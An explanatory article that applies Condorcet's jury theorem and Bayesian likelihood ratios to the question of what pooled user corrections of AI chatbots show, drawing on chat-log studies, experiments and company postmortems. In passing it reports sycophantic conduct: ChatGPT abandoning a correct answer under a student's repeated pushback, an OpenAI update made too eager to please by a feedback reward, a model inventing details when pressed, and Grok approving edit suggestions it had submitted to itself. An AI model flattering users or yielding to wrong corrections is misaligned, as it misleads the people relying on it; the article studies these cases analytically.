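# When many users correct an AI system: Condorcet's jury theorem and correlated errors

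## What are users' corrections evidence of?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer what people type. A *correction* is a user's statement, made in the conversation or through a feedback button, that a model's answer is wrong. The user may or may not offer another answer. Because millions of people talk to the same model, many of them can get the same answer to the same question. A *pool* is all the corrections that different users give to that one answer.

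We can use probability to judge how strongly a pool of corrections supports the conclusion that the model is wrong. The usual starting point is the jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, who asked in 1785 when a majority of jurors or voters is likely to be right. His question makes sense only where there is a correct answer, as with a sum, a date or a rule of a programming language, and complaints that a poem is too sentimental raise other problems.

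### Two corrections from student logs

Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, collected the complete chat histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, a total of 10,536 messages from December 2022 to January 2024. In one conversation, ChatGPT told a student that the mean of a set of scores was 11. The student correctly replied, "isnt it 12.167?", and ChatGPT apologized and agreed.

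Another student disputed a multiple-choice item about a null hypothesis, the default assumption that a statistical test tries to reject. The correct option was (b), that the two groups have the same mean, and ChatGPT chose it several times. The student wrote "thats wrong its A" and kept resubmitting the question. ChatGPT switched back and forth and ended on (a). The same student spent much of the session giving ChatGPT deliberately faulty commands to see how it would respond, so the objection may have been a test rather than an opinion. The wording of the two students' messages doesn't show which student was right, and the mistaken message sounds, if anything, more certain.

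Whether ChatGPT should have given way in either conversation is a separate question from what many such messages would show together. *Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the decision in a single conversation as a choice among four actions: accept the correction, reject it, check the facts, or ask the speaker. The paper's program controls an imaginary household robot in a text-only simulation and picks the action with the lowest expected loss. In one example, a simulated speaker claims that a saltshaker is in a certain cabinet. The program gives the claim an even chance of being true, so accepting and rejecting each have an expected loss of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for asking and 0.10 for looking. The robot looks, finds only a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

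A developer with a pool of corrections wants to know whether the answer is wrong for everyone who receives it, and has evidence from many users instead of one. A model might reasonably keep its answer each time a user objects, since any one user is more likely to be mistaken than the model is, while the developer reasonably concludes from several hundred of the same objections that the answer needs changing.

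### Where corrections come from and where they go

Users' follow-up messages are the plainest source of corrections. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) started with the first 300 conversations with more than one exchange in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chat logs, and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. The remaining 223 contained 101 pieces of feedback, which the paper sorts into categories that don't depend on whether the user was right. Users told the model it was wrong in only 31 of the 101, and in 18 of those they also gave information about the error or how to fix it. In the others, users rephrased their request (37), asked for clarification (24) or expressed approval (9).

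Reading logs by hand is too slow for a large collection, so the same researchers had a language model search for feedback. It marked 134 passages in the hand-read conversations, and 58 of them matched what the human reader had found. The method produced 173,859 examples from the whole collection. A pool gathered this way will therefore include many messages that correct nothing.

Users' reasons for talking to the model also matter, because someone who is testing a chatbot may object just to see what happens. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) points out that users of Chatbot Arena, the website behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, come to compare models. WildChat, another public collection, comes from people who got free access to GPT models for everyday tasks in exchange for their logs.

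Many corrections do not concern facts. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,000 sessions with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, and searched the users' messages for words that signal a correction. Such words appeared in 38.7% of sessions with several user messages. They also appeared in 2.0% of sessions with a single user message, which can hardly be correcting an earlier reply in the same session, so the word list must sometimes flag messages that are not corrections. Of the roughly 12,000 complaints sorted by type, most were about lost context, a wrong approach or a wrong format, and 316 were about invented content. A count of all corrections would greatly overstate how often users dispute facts.

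Feedback buttons are the other main channel. When a user of Claude presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic, which develops the model, stores the whole conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback for analysis, research or training. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the user found an error, disliked the tone or wanted a longer reply.

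The most cautious way to use a pool of corrections is as a reason to investigate. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, says users began reporting worse responses from Claude in early August. The company could not at first tell these reports from the normal variation in feedback, but by late August they were frequent and persistent enough for it to open an investigation, which uncovered three infrastructure bugs. Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, the company's programming tool. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, neither the staff's own use nor internal tests initially reproduced the problem, but the reports led engineers to investigate and trace it to three product changes, one of which contained a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning. Both episodes concerned the general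 quality of a product, but the same caution applies to corrections of a single answer. Some users complain even when nothing is wrong, so a pool of complaints is weak evidence until someone compares it with the usual level of complaints.

Developers can also let corrections change an answer directly. Grokipedia, Elon Musk's alternative to Wikipedia, lets readers suggest edits, and the chatbot Grok decides whether to approve them. In 2026 contributors to Lawfare noticed that suggestions had sat in review for more than six weeks. When they submitted the simple, well-sourced fact that SpaceX had launched its initial public offering, they saw that other users had already suggested it without any effect on the article. PPC Land's *Grokipedia halts edits on April 24, leaving 13,002 suggestions stuck* reports an analysis of 225,496 suggested edits, which found that another 8,658 had been approved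 but never reached the page. The number of suggestions also doesn't equal the number of people who made them, because by February 2026 Grok was submitting most of the suggestions to itself, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026).

Finally, a developer can train on the pool. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a reward signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI thought that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", which may well be true. But it also came to believe that the new reward had helped make the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and it began withdrawing the update within days.

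Don-Yehiya and colleagues got a better result, though it was modest and on a small scale. They trained a model on approving messages and then on corrections, and GPT-4 as judge preferred its replies to the untuned original's in 79% of comparisons. Training on randomly chosen chats had already produced a 75% preference rate, so most of the gain probably came from training on any conversations rather than from users' opinions of the answers.

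### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Suppose that a model answers A to a question with two possible answers, A and B, and that many users tell it that the answer is B. This case will serve throughout. With only two answers available, "the model is wrong" and "B is true" amount to the same claim. (If there were five possible answers, the model could be wrong and the users as well.)

Before looking at the corrections, a developer has some idea of how likely the model is to be wrong. If the model gets 95% of similar questions right, the probability of an error is 5%, and the *prior odds* that it is wrong are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19.

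What a correction adds depends on how much more often users make it when the model is wrong than when it is right. The *likelihood ratio* expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | model wrong) ÷ P(evidence | model right)

The vertical bar reads "given that". If 2% of users object to a wrong answer and 0.5% object to a right one, an objection has a likelihood ratio of 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then takes a simple form:

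posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the developer hears from one randomly chosen user and that user objects, the probability that the model is wrong rises from 5% to about 17% (from odds of 1:19 to 4:19). The model is still probably right, but the developer has more reason to check.

The strength of an objection as evidence depends only on the ratio of how often users object to wrong answers to how often they object to right ones. If 40% of users objected to wrong answers and 10% to right ones, the ratio would again be 4. If users objected equally often in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and an objection wouldn't be evidence either way. A ratio below 1 would make an objection evidence that the model is right, which can happen when most people share a misconception about the question.

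### Independence and correlation

With two objections it is tempting to multiply again and get 16. Whether that is legitimate depends on how the two users are connected.

Two users are *independent* if learning whether one of them is right does not change the probability that the other is. Independent users' answers can still be correlated. Suppose that both users are fairly reliable and the first says B. B is then more likely to be true, so the second user is also more likely to say B. This correlation is not suspicious, because it exists only because both users are responding to the truth.

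The developer may multiply likelihood ratios only if the users' statements are *conditionally independent*, which here means independent once the truth is known. Suppose someone already knows that A is correct and then hears the first user say B. If the statements are conditionally independent, hearing this doesn't help them predict what the second user will say. But if both users watched the same mistaken video, the first user's error is a sign that the second will probably make it too, even to someone who knows that A is correct. Shared sources are the most obvious reason conditional independence can fail, but not the only one.

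*Correlation*, written ρ, measures how strongly two users tend to be right or wrong together, from 0 for no linear link to 1 for always together. Suppose two users are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases. If ρ is 1, they are right on exactly the same questions, so both are right in 70% of cases and the second user's answer adds nothing to the first. If ρ is 0.5, both are right in 59.5% of cases, halfway between the two. Each user is equally reliable in all three situations, but the second user's answer adds less to the first as ρ rises.

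### Why the number of objections misleads

Counting objections can be very misleading, even with conditional independence. Suppose that 1,000 users see the answer and 12 object, with the same rates as before. Each objection multiplies the odds that the model is wrong by 4, so 12 objections multiply them by about 17 million. With prior odds of 1 to 19, the model would almost certainly be wrong.

The calculation leaves out the 988 people who said nothing, and their silence is evidence too. A user stays silent with probability 98% if the answer is wrong and 99.5% if it is right, so each silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.995, or about 0.985. That is very close to 1, and one silence hardly matters. But 988 of them multiply to about 0.0000003. The full calculation is

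4¹² × (0.98 ÷ 0.995)⁹⁸⁸ ≈ 5

The developer's odds rise from 1 to 19 to about 5 to 19, a probability of roughly 21%. The shift is no larger because 12 objections falls between the roughly 20 expected from 1,000 users if the answer is wrong and the 5 expected if it is right. If only 10 people had objected, the pooled evidence would have favored the model by about 3 to 1. If the same 12 objections had come from 2,000 users, it would have favored the model by more than 700,000 to 1. The number of complaints is therefore nearly meaningless without the number of people who saw the answer. A developer can look that up, but an outsider reading complaints on a forum usually cannot.

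The answer of 5 still assumes that the users are conditionally independent. If all 12 objectors had taken their view from one video, the calculation would count a single piece of evidence twelve times. Silence can also have a common cause, such as a feedback button that is hard to find or a subject so obscure that almost nobody could spot the error. The calculation also treats the rates of 2% and 0.5% as known, but a developer would have to estimate them from answers that someone had independently checked.

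Jury theory avoids the problem of silence by assuming that every member votes, and most of what follows makes the same assumption. Each user gives a *verdict*, A or B, and is right with probability *p*, the user's *competence*. If competence is the same whichever answer is true, a verdict for B has a likelihood ratio of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and a verdict for A has the inverse. A verdict from a user who is right 60% of the time therefore multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 1.5. In practice, corrections come from the few users who object, and they may know more or less than the silent majority.

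## What does Condorcet's jury theorem prove?

Condorcet's theorem is about a group that chooses between two alternatives by majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* sets out a modern version with these premises:

- One alternative is correct, and which one it is doesn't depend on how the group votes.
- Every voter has the same competence *p*, and *p* is greater than one half.
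- The voters are independent.

If the premises hold, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right than the majority of a smaller one. The probability that the majority is right also tends to 1 as the group grows without limit. (Group sizes are odd, to rule out ties.)

### Why larger groups do better

For *n* voters, the probability that the majority is right is

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, h) × pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, added up over every h greater than n ÷ 2

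Here *h* is the number of voters who are right. The chance that *h* particular voters are right and the rest are wrong is pʰ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʰ, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to pick those *h* voters. With three voters and *p* = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, slightly more often than the 60% for one voter alone.

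In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) calculated the probability for larger groups. The top two rows of this table come from their results, and the bottom two are 100% minus those figures.

| Competence | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75.3% | 97.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.51 | 52.7% | 58.0% | 73.7% |
| 0.49 | 47.3% | 42.0% | 26.3% |
| 0.40 | 24.7% | 2.1% | almost 0% |

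Reliability rises because new voters are more likely to correct a wrong result than to overturn a right one. Suppose two people join a group of odd size. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both newcomers side with the minority. If the group was one person and all three people have competence 0.6, the newcomers correct a wrong result with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right one with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference, 0.048, raises the group's reliability from 60% to 64.8%. One-vote splits are rarer in larger groups, so each further pair of voters helps less, but a new pair is always *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one.

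The limit follows from the law of large numbers, by which the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses settles near the probability of heads on one toss. If voters are independent and each is right with the same probability *p*, the share who are right likewise settles near *p* as the group grows. The typical distance between that share and *p*, known as the standard deviation, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). For *p* = 0.6, it is about 0.049 with 101 voters and 0.0049 with 10,001. The majority is wrong only if the share falls below 0.5, which is about two standard deviations below *p* in the smaller group and twenty in the larger one.

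This argument favors the truth only if *p* is above one half. If *p* is 0.4, the share of voters who are right settles near 0.4 as the group grows, and the majority of a large group is almost certain to be wrong. The table also shows how sensitive the result is to *p* near one half. Few people could tell from experience whether users are right 51% or 49% of the time on some kind of question, but that difference determines whether a bigger crowd is more or less likely to be right.

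### Reading the votes by their margin

The figure of 97.9% is the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority of 101 voters will be right. A developer who already has the verdicts wants to know how likely B is to be true given those verdicts. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) showed that, under the theorem's premises, the verdicts affect this probability only through the margin between the two sides.

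The reason is simple if competence is also symmetric, meaning that users are equally likely to be right whichever answer is true. A verdict for B then has the likelihood ratio given earlier, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), and a verdict for A has its inverse, so opposing verdicts cancel. That leaves

likelihood ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵐ

where *m* is the number of verdicts for B minus the number for A. List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 with one that votes 507 to 493. If jurors in both have the same competence, the narrow vote is the stronger evidence, because its margin is 14 instead of 12. At *p* = 0.6 the ratios are about 292 and 130.

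A vote of 51 to 50, by contrast, is no stronger evidence than one person's verdict, although the majority of such a group is right 97.9% of the time. Suppose the developer learned only that most of 101 users chose B, not the margin. The likelihood ratio would be 0.979 ÷ 0.021, or about 47. With the same prior odds as before, 1 to 19, the odds that the model is wrong become 47 to 19, which makes B about 71% likely. B would be 97.9% likely, as the theorem's figure suggests, only if the two answers had been equally likely to begin with.

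With the full count in hand and *p* = 0.6, the developer needs a margin of 8 before B becomes more likely than A. A margin of 7 gives a ratio of about 17, just short of the 19 required, while a margin of 8 gives about 26. The margin needed depends heavily on competence:

| Competence | Margin that makes B more likely than A | Margin that makes B at least 99% likely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 74 | 189 |
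| 0.55 | 15 | 38 |
| 0.60 | 8 | 19 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 4 |

A developer might instead choose a rule such as "reconsider the answer if two thirds of users reject it". List argues that a fixed proportion is a poor test under these premises. The two-thirds rule requires a margin of only 4 votes among 12 voters but more than 3,000 among 10,000. If users have a competence of 0.6, about 60% of a large group will reject a wrong answer. Rejections will almost never reach two thirds, so the rule will miss nearly every error.

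### When the evidence looks too strong

At *p* = 0.6, a margin of 100 has a likelihood ratio of about 4 × 10¹⁷. A developer who gets such a number should doubt the premises before trusting the conclusion. Suppose that on one question in a thousand, a misconception makes users vote for B as heavily when it is false as they would if it were true. The votes are then at least a thousandth as likely when the model is right as when it is wrong, so their likelihood ratio can't exceed 1,000 at any margin. Even a small doubt about the premises matters far more than the last 80 votes of the margin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that theorems implying that huge groups are infallible may be arguments against their own premises.

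The votes themselves can show that an assumption is wrong. A margin of 100 among 10,000 users means a split of 5,050 to 4,950. If users had a competence of 0.6, about 6,000 of them would have chosen the right answer, and a nearly even split would be practically impossible. Likewise, if the 1,000 jurors in List's narrow jury had a competence of 0.6, the vote should have been close to 600 to 400 one way or the other. A split of 507 to 493 points to a competence near one half. At a competence of 0.51, its margin of 14 gives a likelihood ratio of only about 1.75. List's result is correct when competence is known and equal in the two juries, but someone who must estimate competence from the votes has good reason to find the unanimous jury more convincing.

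In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) turn this idea into a test. If a large group of independent voters splits 60 to 40, their competence must be about 0.6 or about 0.4, and an observer must decide which is more believable. The choice is easier with a 70 to 30 split for anyone who doubts that people are right only 30% of the time.

But a landslide can also suggest that voters did not judge independently. Only two US senators voted against the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorized military action in Vietnam, so about 98% of the votes were in favor. Goodin and Estlund find it equally incredible that politicians would be 98% or 2% reliable on almost any subject. They conclude that the senators were not judging independently and had all relied on President Johnson's false account of events. If 98% of users give the same verdict on a difficult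 question, a developer should likewise look for a shared source, though on an easy sum nearly everyone may simply be right.

### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, the group can choose whichever gets the most votes, even if that is less than half of them. List and Goodin proved that the probability of this answer being correct also approaches 1 as the group grows, provided that voters are independent and each is more likely to choose the correct answer than any particular wrong one. Voters' competence can therefore be well below one half. In one of their examples with five answers, each voter chooses the correct one with probability 35%, a tempting wrong one with probability 20% and each of the other three with probability 15%. The correct answer gets the most votes 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101.

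A verdict from someone who is right 35% of the time would count against their chosen answer if there were only two options, but with five it can count in favor, because mistakes are spread over several answers. If the mistakes are spread evenly, each wrong answer attracts 65% ÷ 4, or about 16%, of the verdicts, so a verdict for B multiplies the odds of B against A by 35 ÷ 16.25, or about 2.2. Ten users who reject the model's answer and all propose B therefore give better evidence for B than ten who propose different answers.

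That advantage disappears when one mistake is more common than the correct answer. If 40% of users share a misconception and 35% know the correct answer, a larger group makes it more likely that the misconception will get the most votes.

Some users reject the model's answer without offering another, which turns the question into a choice between one specific answer and everything else. Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* that this can lower competence when the specific answer is true. It seems unlikely that someone ate exactly 139 corn flakes for breakfast, even if they did. Users may likewise doubt a chatbot's figure because it is very precise. They would usually be right, since most precise guesses are wrong, but they would tend to reject correct figures too.

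### Voters with different abilities

The theorem assumes that voters are equally competent. Without that assumption, adding voters can make the majority less accurate. Suppose someone who is right 90% of the time is joined by two people who are each right 60% of the time. The majority of the three is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two newcomers sometimes outvote the first person when that person is right.

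Dietrich and Spiekermann explain that the theorem's limit can hold even when adding voters sometimes makes the majority less accurate. If voters are independent and their average competence settles at a level above one half, the majority still becomes almost certain to be right in a large enough group. The limit can also fail if each newcomer is less competent than the last and competence falls toward one half quickly enough, in which case a huge group may do no better than a coin toss.

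If the voters are chosen at random from a large pool of people who all have a competence above one half, larger groups again have an advantage, because they contain, on average, the same mix of able and less able people as smaller ones. The users who correct an AI system may not be a random sample. For example, specialists may be the first to notice an error in an answer about tax law, and people who know less may join in once the error is being discussed online.

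A developer who knew how competent each user was could do better than a simple majority by giving each verdict its own likelihood ratio. A verdict from the person who is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9, so outweighing it would take six opposing verdicts from people who are right 60% of the time. A verdict from anyone who is right less than half the time would count as evidence for the opposite verdict. Dietrich and Spiekermann report an argument that such people should be rare, since anyone who discovered that they were usually wrong could improve by reversing their judgments. But discovering this requires feedback, and a user who has a misconception about one question may never find out.

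### Do users of an AI system fit the premises?

Condorcet's jurors choose between two alternatives without being told which one is probably right. Users who correct a chatbot have already read its answer, often with an explanation, and many will be inclined to accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that users are right 95% of the time when the model's answer A is correct, but only 30% of the time when the correct answer is B. If the model is right on 95% of questions, these users are right about 92% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.30). Their overall accuracy is well above the 50% that the theorem requires, but when the model is wrong, about 70% of them endorse its mistake, and the majority of a large group almost always does.

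The theorem doesn't apply to these users because they are not independent. They tend to be right or wrong together, depending on whether the model is right. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the usual remedy, which is to require conditional independence given the truth and a competence above one half *whichever* alternative is true. The theorem's conclusions hold under those premises, but these users don't meet them, since their competence is only 30% when B is true.

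Their verdicts would still be good evidence for a developer who knew these rates and could treat the users as conditionally independent. A verdict for B has a likelihood ratio of 0.30 ÷ 0.05 = 6, and a verdict for A has one of 0.70 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.74. If ten users split 3 for B and 7 for A, a majority vote would keep the model's answer, but the overall likelihood ratio is about 25 in favor of B, which is enough to overcome the prior odds of 1 to 19.

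The margin rule fails here too, because it depends on symmetric competence. Under symmetric competence, one verdict for B and one for A would cancel, but here the pair multiplies the odds of B by about 4.4. List shows that in a case like this, the same margin becomes stronger evidence for B as the number of voters grows. If users were better at recognizing B than A, the same margin would become weaker evidence. So a single figure for users' accuracy is not enough to weigh their verdicts.

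Independence given the truth is also doubtful, even for users who never communicate. They have all read the same answer, and a confusing sentence in it can mislead many of them at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a favorable case in which several doctors each run their own test on a patient, so every additional doctor brings new evidence. Even then, something unusual about the patient could distort all the tests. Users who run code that the model wrote are in a similar position. Each has tested the code, but if they all have the same outdated version of the programming language, they may all report an error that isn't the model's fault.

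Condorcet's theorem also assumes that every juror votes, whereas users choose whether to respond. People who accept an answer rarely write to say so, and their silence is evidence too, so twelve objections with no message in the model's defense are not equivalent to List's unanimous jury. A juror votes only once, but a user can repeat the same objection, like the student who kept resubmitting the question about the null hypothesis.

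The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this can depend on how the question is phrased. Asking British voters whether they "prefer" to stay in the European Union asks for a preference, but asking whether membership is "better for the UK" seems to ask for a judgment that could be true or false. Users' questions are often ambiguous in more ordinary ways. A question about the population of Paris could refer to the city, which has about 2 million inhabitants, or the metropolitan area, which has more than 10 million. If a chatbot gives one figure and a thousand users insist on the other, their corrections show which meaning they had in mind, but the chatbot's answer may still be correct for the other meaning.

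Some questions, such as who committed an unsolved crime, also have a correct answer that the available evidence doesn't settle. If everyone studies the same incomplete records, a larger group can be better at judging what those records suggest. But if the records point to the wrong person, a larger group will be more likely to name that person.

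## How often are users right when they correct an AI system?

A user's correction can be good evidence that the model is wrong even if most corrections are mistaken. The jury theorem requires voters to be right more than half the time, but this requirement doesn't apply directly to the share of corrections that are right, because corrections come only from users who choose to object.

### Why most objections can be mistaken

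Suppose, as before, that 2% of users object to a wrong answer and 0.5% object to a right one. The table shows what happens when a model gives 100,000 answers, each to one user.

| Model accuracy | Objections to wrong answers | Objections to right answers | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| 95% | 100 | 475 | about 17% |
| 99% | 20 | 495 | about 4% |

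Users behave the same way in every row, so an objection always has a likelihood ratio of 4. The share of objections that are right falls as accuracy rises because a more accurate model gives users fewer errors to catch and more right answers to dispute by mistake. Most objections are right only if their likelihood ratio is higher than the odds that the model is right, which are 4 to 1 at 80% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%.

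Users' objections can also be mostly right but uninformative. Suppose a model gets 60% of questions on an obscure subject wrong and users object at random. Then 60% of their objections are right, but the likelihood ratio is 1, so the developer learns nothing from them.

A pool can be strong evidence even when few objections are right overall, because mistaken objections scatter over many right answers while correct ones collect on the few wrong answers. Suppose that 1,000 users see one answer from the model that is 99% accurate and 20 object, the number to expect if it is wrong. If the users are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio is

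4²⁰ × (0.98 ÷ 0.995)⁹⁸⁰ ≈ 377,000

This turns prior odds of 1 to 99 that the model is wrong into odds of about 3,800 to 1, although only 4% of all objections to its answers are right.

On short factual questions, current models fall in the lower half of the table. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) put 70 such questions to 14 models. Two language model judges rated 95.5% and 96.6% of the 980 answers as correct, and a manual check of 50 answers was consistent with their ratings. At 96% accuracy, about 14% of the objections in the example would be right.

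Longer replies are more likely to be counted as wrong, because a single mistake is enough. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 conversations and found 12 responses that contained factual claims. Nine of these responses had at least one error, usually a plausible one, such as a slightly inexact number or an invented book attributed to a real author. A user who objects to such a reply may be right about a detail even if the main answer is correct.

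The table also assumes that users' ability to spot errors remains constant as the model improves. This may be too optimistic, because a better model's remaining errors are probably harder to notice. If only 0.75% of users objected to wrong answers, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5. This is a reason for caution with old chat logs. Most of the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M were with Vicuna-13B, a small open model from 2023, whose mistakes may have been much easier to catch than a newer model's.

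### Do users object more often when the model is wrong?

A search for studies that check ordinary users' factual corrections against the truth found none, though it was far from exhaustive.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) comes closest to answering this question. Its exploratory analysis of real conversations examined how users responded after a chatbot challenged or endorsed their position. A language model judged whether the chatbot was right to do so.

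| What the chatbot did | Users who pushed back when it was right | Users who pushed back when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Endorsed the user's position | 7.2% | 12.2% | 1.7 |

The likelihood ratios implied by the percentages are well below the 4 in the example. If a model is right 95% of the time, an objection with a ratio of 1.2 raises the probability that the model is wrong from 5% to only about 6%.

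The true ratios may be higher. When another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 150 of the challenges again, real users pushed back on 14% of the correct answers and 27% of the incorrect ones, a ratio of about 1.9. The two sets of judgments agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). Random labeling mistakes would mix right and wrong answers in each group, which would pull the measured ratio toward 1. Neither set of labels can replace checking the facts.

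The same analysis gives a reason not to estimate users' competence from simulations. Luna, a language model playing the part of a user, pushed back against 21.1% of correct challenges and 48.8% of incorrect ones. It also disputed 58.1% of incorrect endorsements, arguing against the position it was supposed to hold. In 10 of 20 such conversations, Luna corrected the user's own claim, and no real user did so. A developer who tested a method of pooling corrections on simulated users would therefore probably overestimate how well it works.

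Developers already use factual corrections from real users. According to *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts where users had flagged factual errors, and its individual claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2. This comparison doesn't measure how many of the users' flags were right.

### Do people notice a chatbot's mistakes?

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which answers will be wrong. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave each of 199 people six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The correct answer was the Champawat tigress of Nepal and northern India, but some participants saw the chatbot choose the Anopheles mosquito. Participants could search the web or consult other chatbots,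 and they earned a small bonus for accuracy.

Participants' odds of answering correctly were still almost eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. But the researchers chose questions on which sources conflict, and used the most common misleading answer in search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. So people may do considerably better when a chatbot makes ordinary errors.

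The experiment also shows why skepticism is different from competence. After each question, participants rated how difficult they thought it was for the chatbot. When this rating was one standard deviation higher, the odds that they had rejected a wrong answer were about 6.5 times as high, but the odds that they had rejected a right answer were also about 4.7 times as high. Users who doubt everything object more often, but each of their objections is weak evidence. (Participants gave the rating after answering, so some may have called a question difficult because they had already decided that the chatbot was wrong.)

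Participants who felt more familiar with the topic did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong, apparently because they agreed with it more. Those who were more familiar with AI terms such as "hallucination" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, with no clear difference when it was right.

Most participants either always checked the chatbot's answers or never did. Of the 199, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who visited more of these sites were no more accurate, perhaps because the sites often repeated the chatbot's mistake. Those who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate. About half the participants saw a warm version of the chatbot that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis, which about doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

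Users look somewhat better on more ordinary exam questions. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) had people answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with the help of either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. When the researchers tested the models alone, their average accuracy differed by 25 percentage points. When people used them, the gap was only 9 points, or 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. One reason is that people described the questions less clearly than the researchers had. Another is that people sometimes recognized mistakes in the models' reasoning, and Llama made more of them.

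That second reason suggests that users help most when they correct a weak model. In an earlier trial, Chang and colleagues found that college mathematics was too hard for most people, who tended to accept the model's first answer. If a strong model's errors are mainly on questions this hard, most users won't be able to correct them.

Outside an exam, users may have no reason to suspect a mistake. In *WikiChat* (2023), 40 people talked about a recent topic with either GPT-4 or a chatbot that drew on Wikipedia. Participants praised some conversations that contained many plausible errors they hadn't noticed. The problem isn't confined to these two models, which are now old. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, two users preferred the response with the most mistakes.

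One user in the same study knew a great deal about Italian comics and kept questioning the model until it invented something. Another asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda. Both rejected what a model had told them, so simply counting objections would give them equal weight.

### How many complaints are about facts?

Chat logs contain far more objections than any experiment, but many aren't about whether an answer is true. In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat. About 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers checked 200 messages by hand and found the negative and positive labels mostly accurate.

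Users complained 17 times as often as they praised, so a developer can't subtract complaints from praise as if they were opposing votes. Most users moved on without doing either. About 86% of the neutral messages the researchers inspected were new requests unrelated to the previous reply.

Many negative messages are about what the user wanted. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. The first recipe may have been good, and the next person may want cheese. The researchers had a language model decide which negative feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it accepted 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample. The accepted feedback is not necessarily about factual errors, since a reply can also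 be too vague or too long for everyone.

Users also complain about refusals, and these complaints don't necessarily dispute a fact. A user may object when a model declines a dangerous request, even though the refusal was correct. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) found that refusals in WildChat were associated with relatively more challenges from users, by a ratio of 1.55. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that fewer than 1% of WildChat responses were refusals, so they can account for only a small part of complaints.

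Training on even a small number of unjustified complaints can do a lot of damage. Peng and colleagues used about 186,000 pieces of feedback to train a reward model, a program that scores other models' replies. Before training, they relabeled about 572 complaints about justified refusals. When they skipped this step, the smaller version of the reward model fell from 90.4% to 28.5% accuracy on test questions where refusing was correct.

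### Is users' feedback useful to a developer?

Two groups of researchers have reached different conclusions about the value of feedback from chat logs. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi took replies that users had complained about and had GPT-4o-mini write two new versions of each, one after reading the complaint and one from the original request alone. A reward model then compared the two versions. On conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, it chose the version informed by the complaint 48% of the time when it could read the complaint and 19% of the time when it could not.

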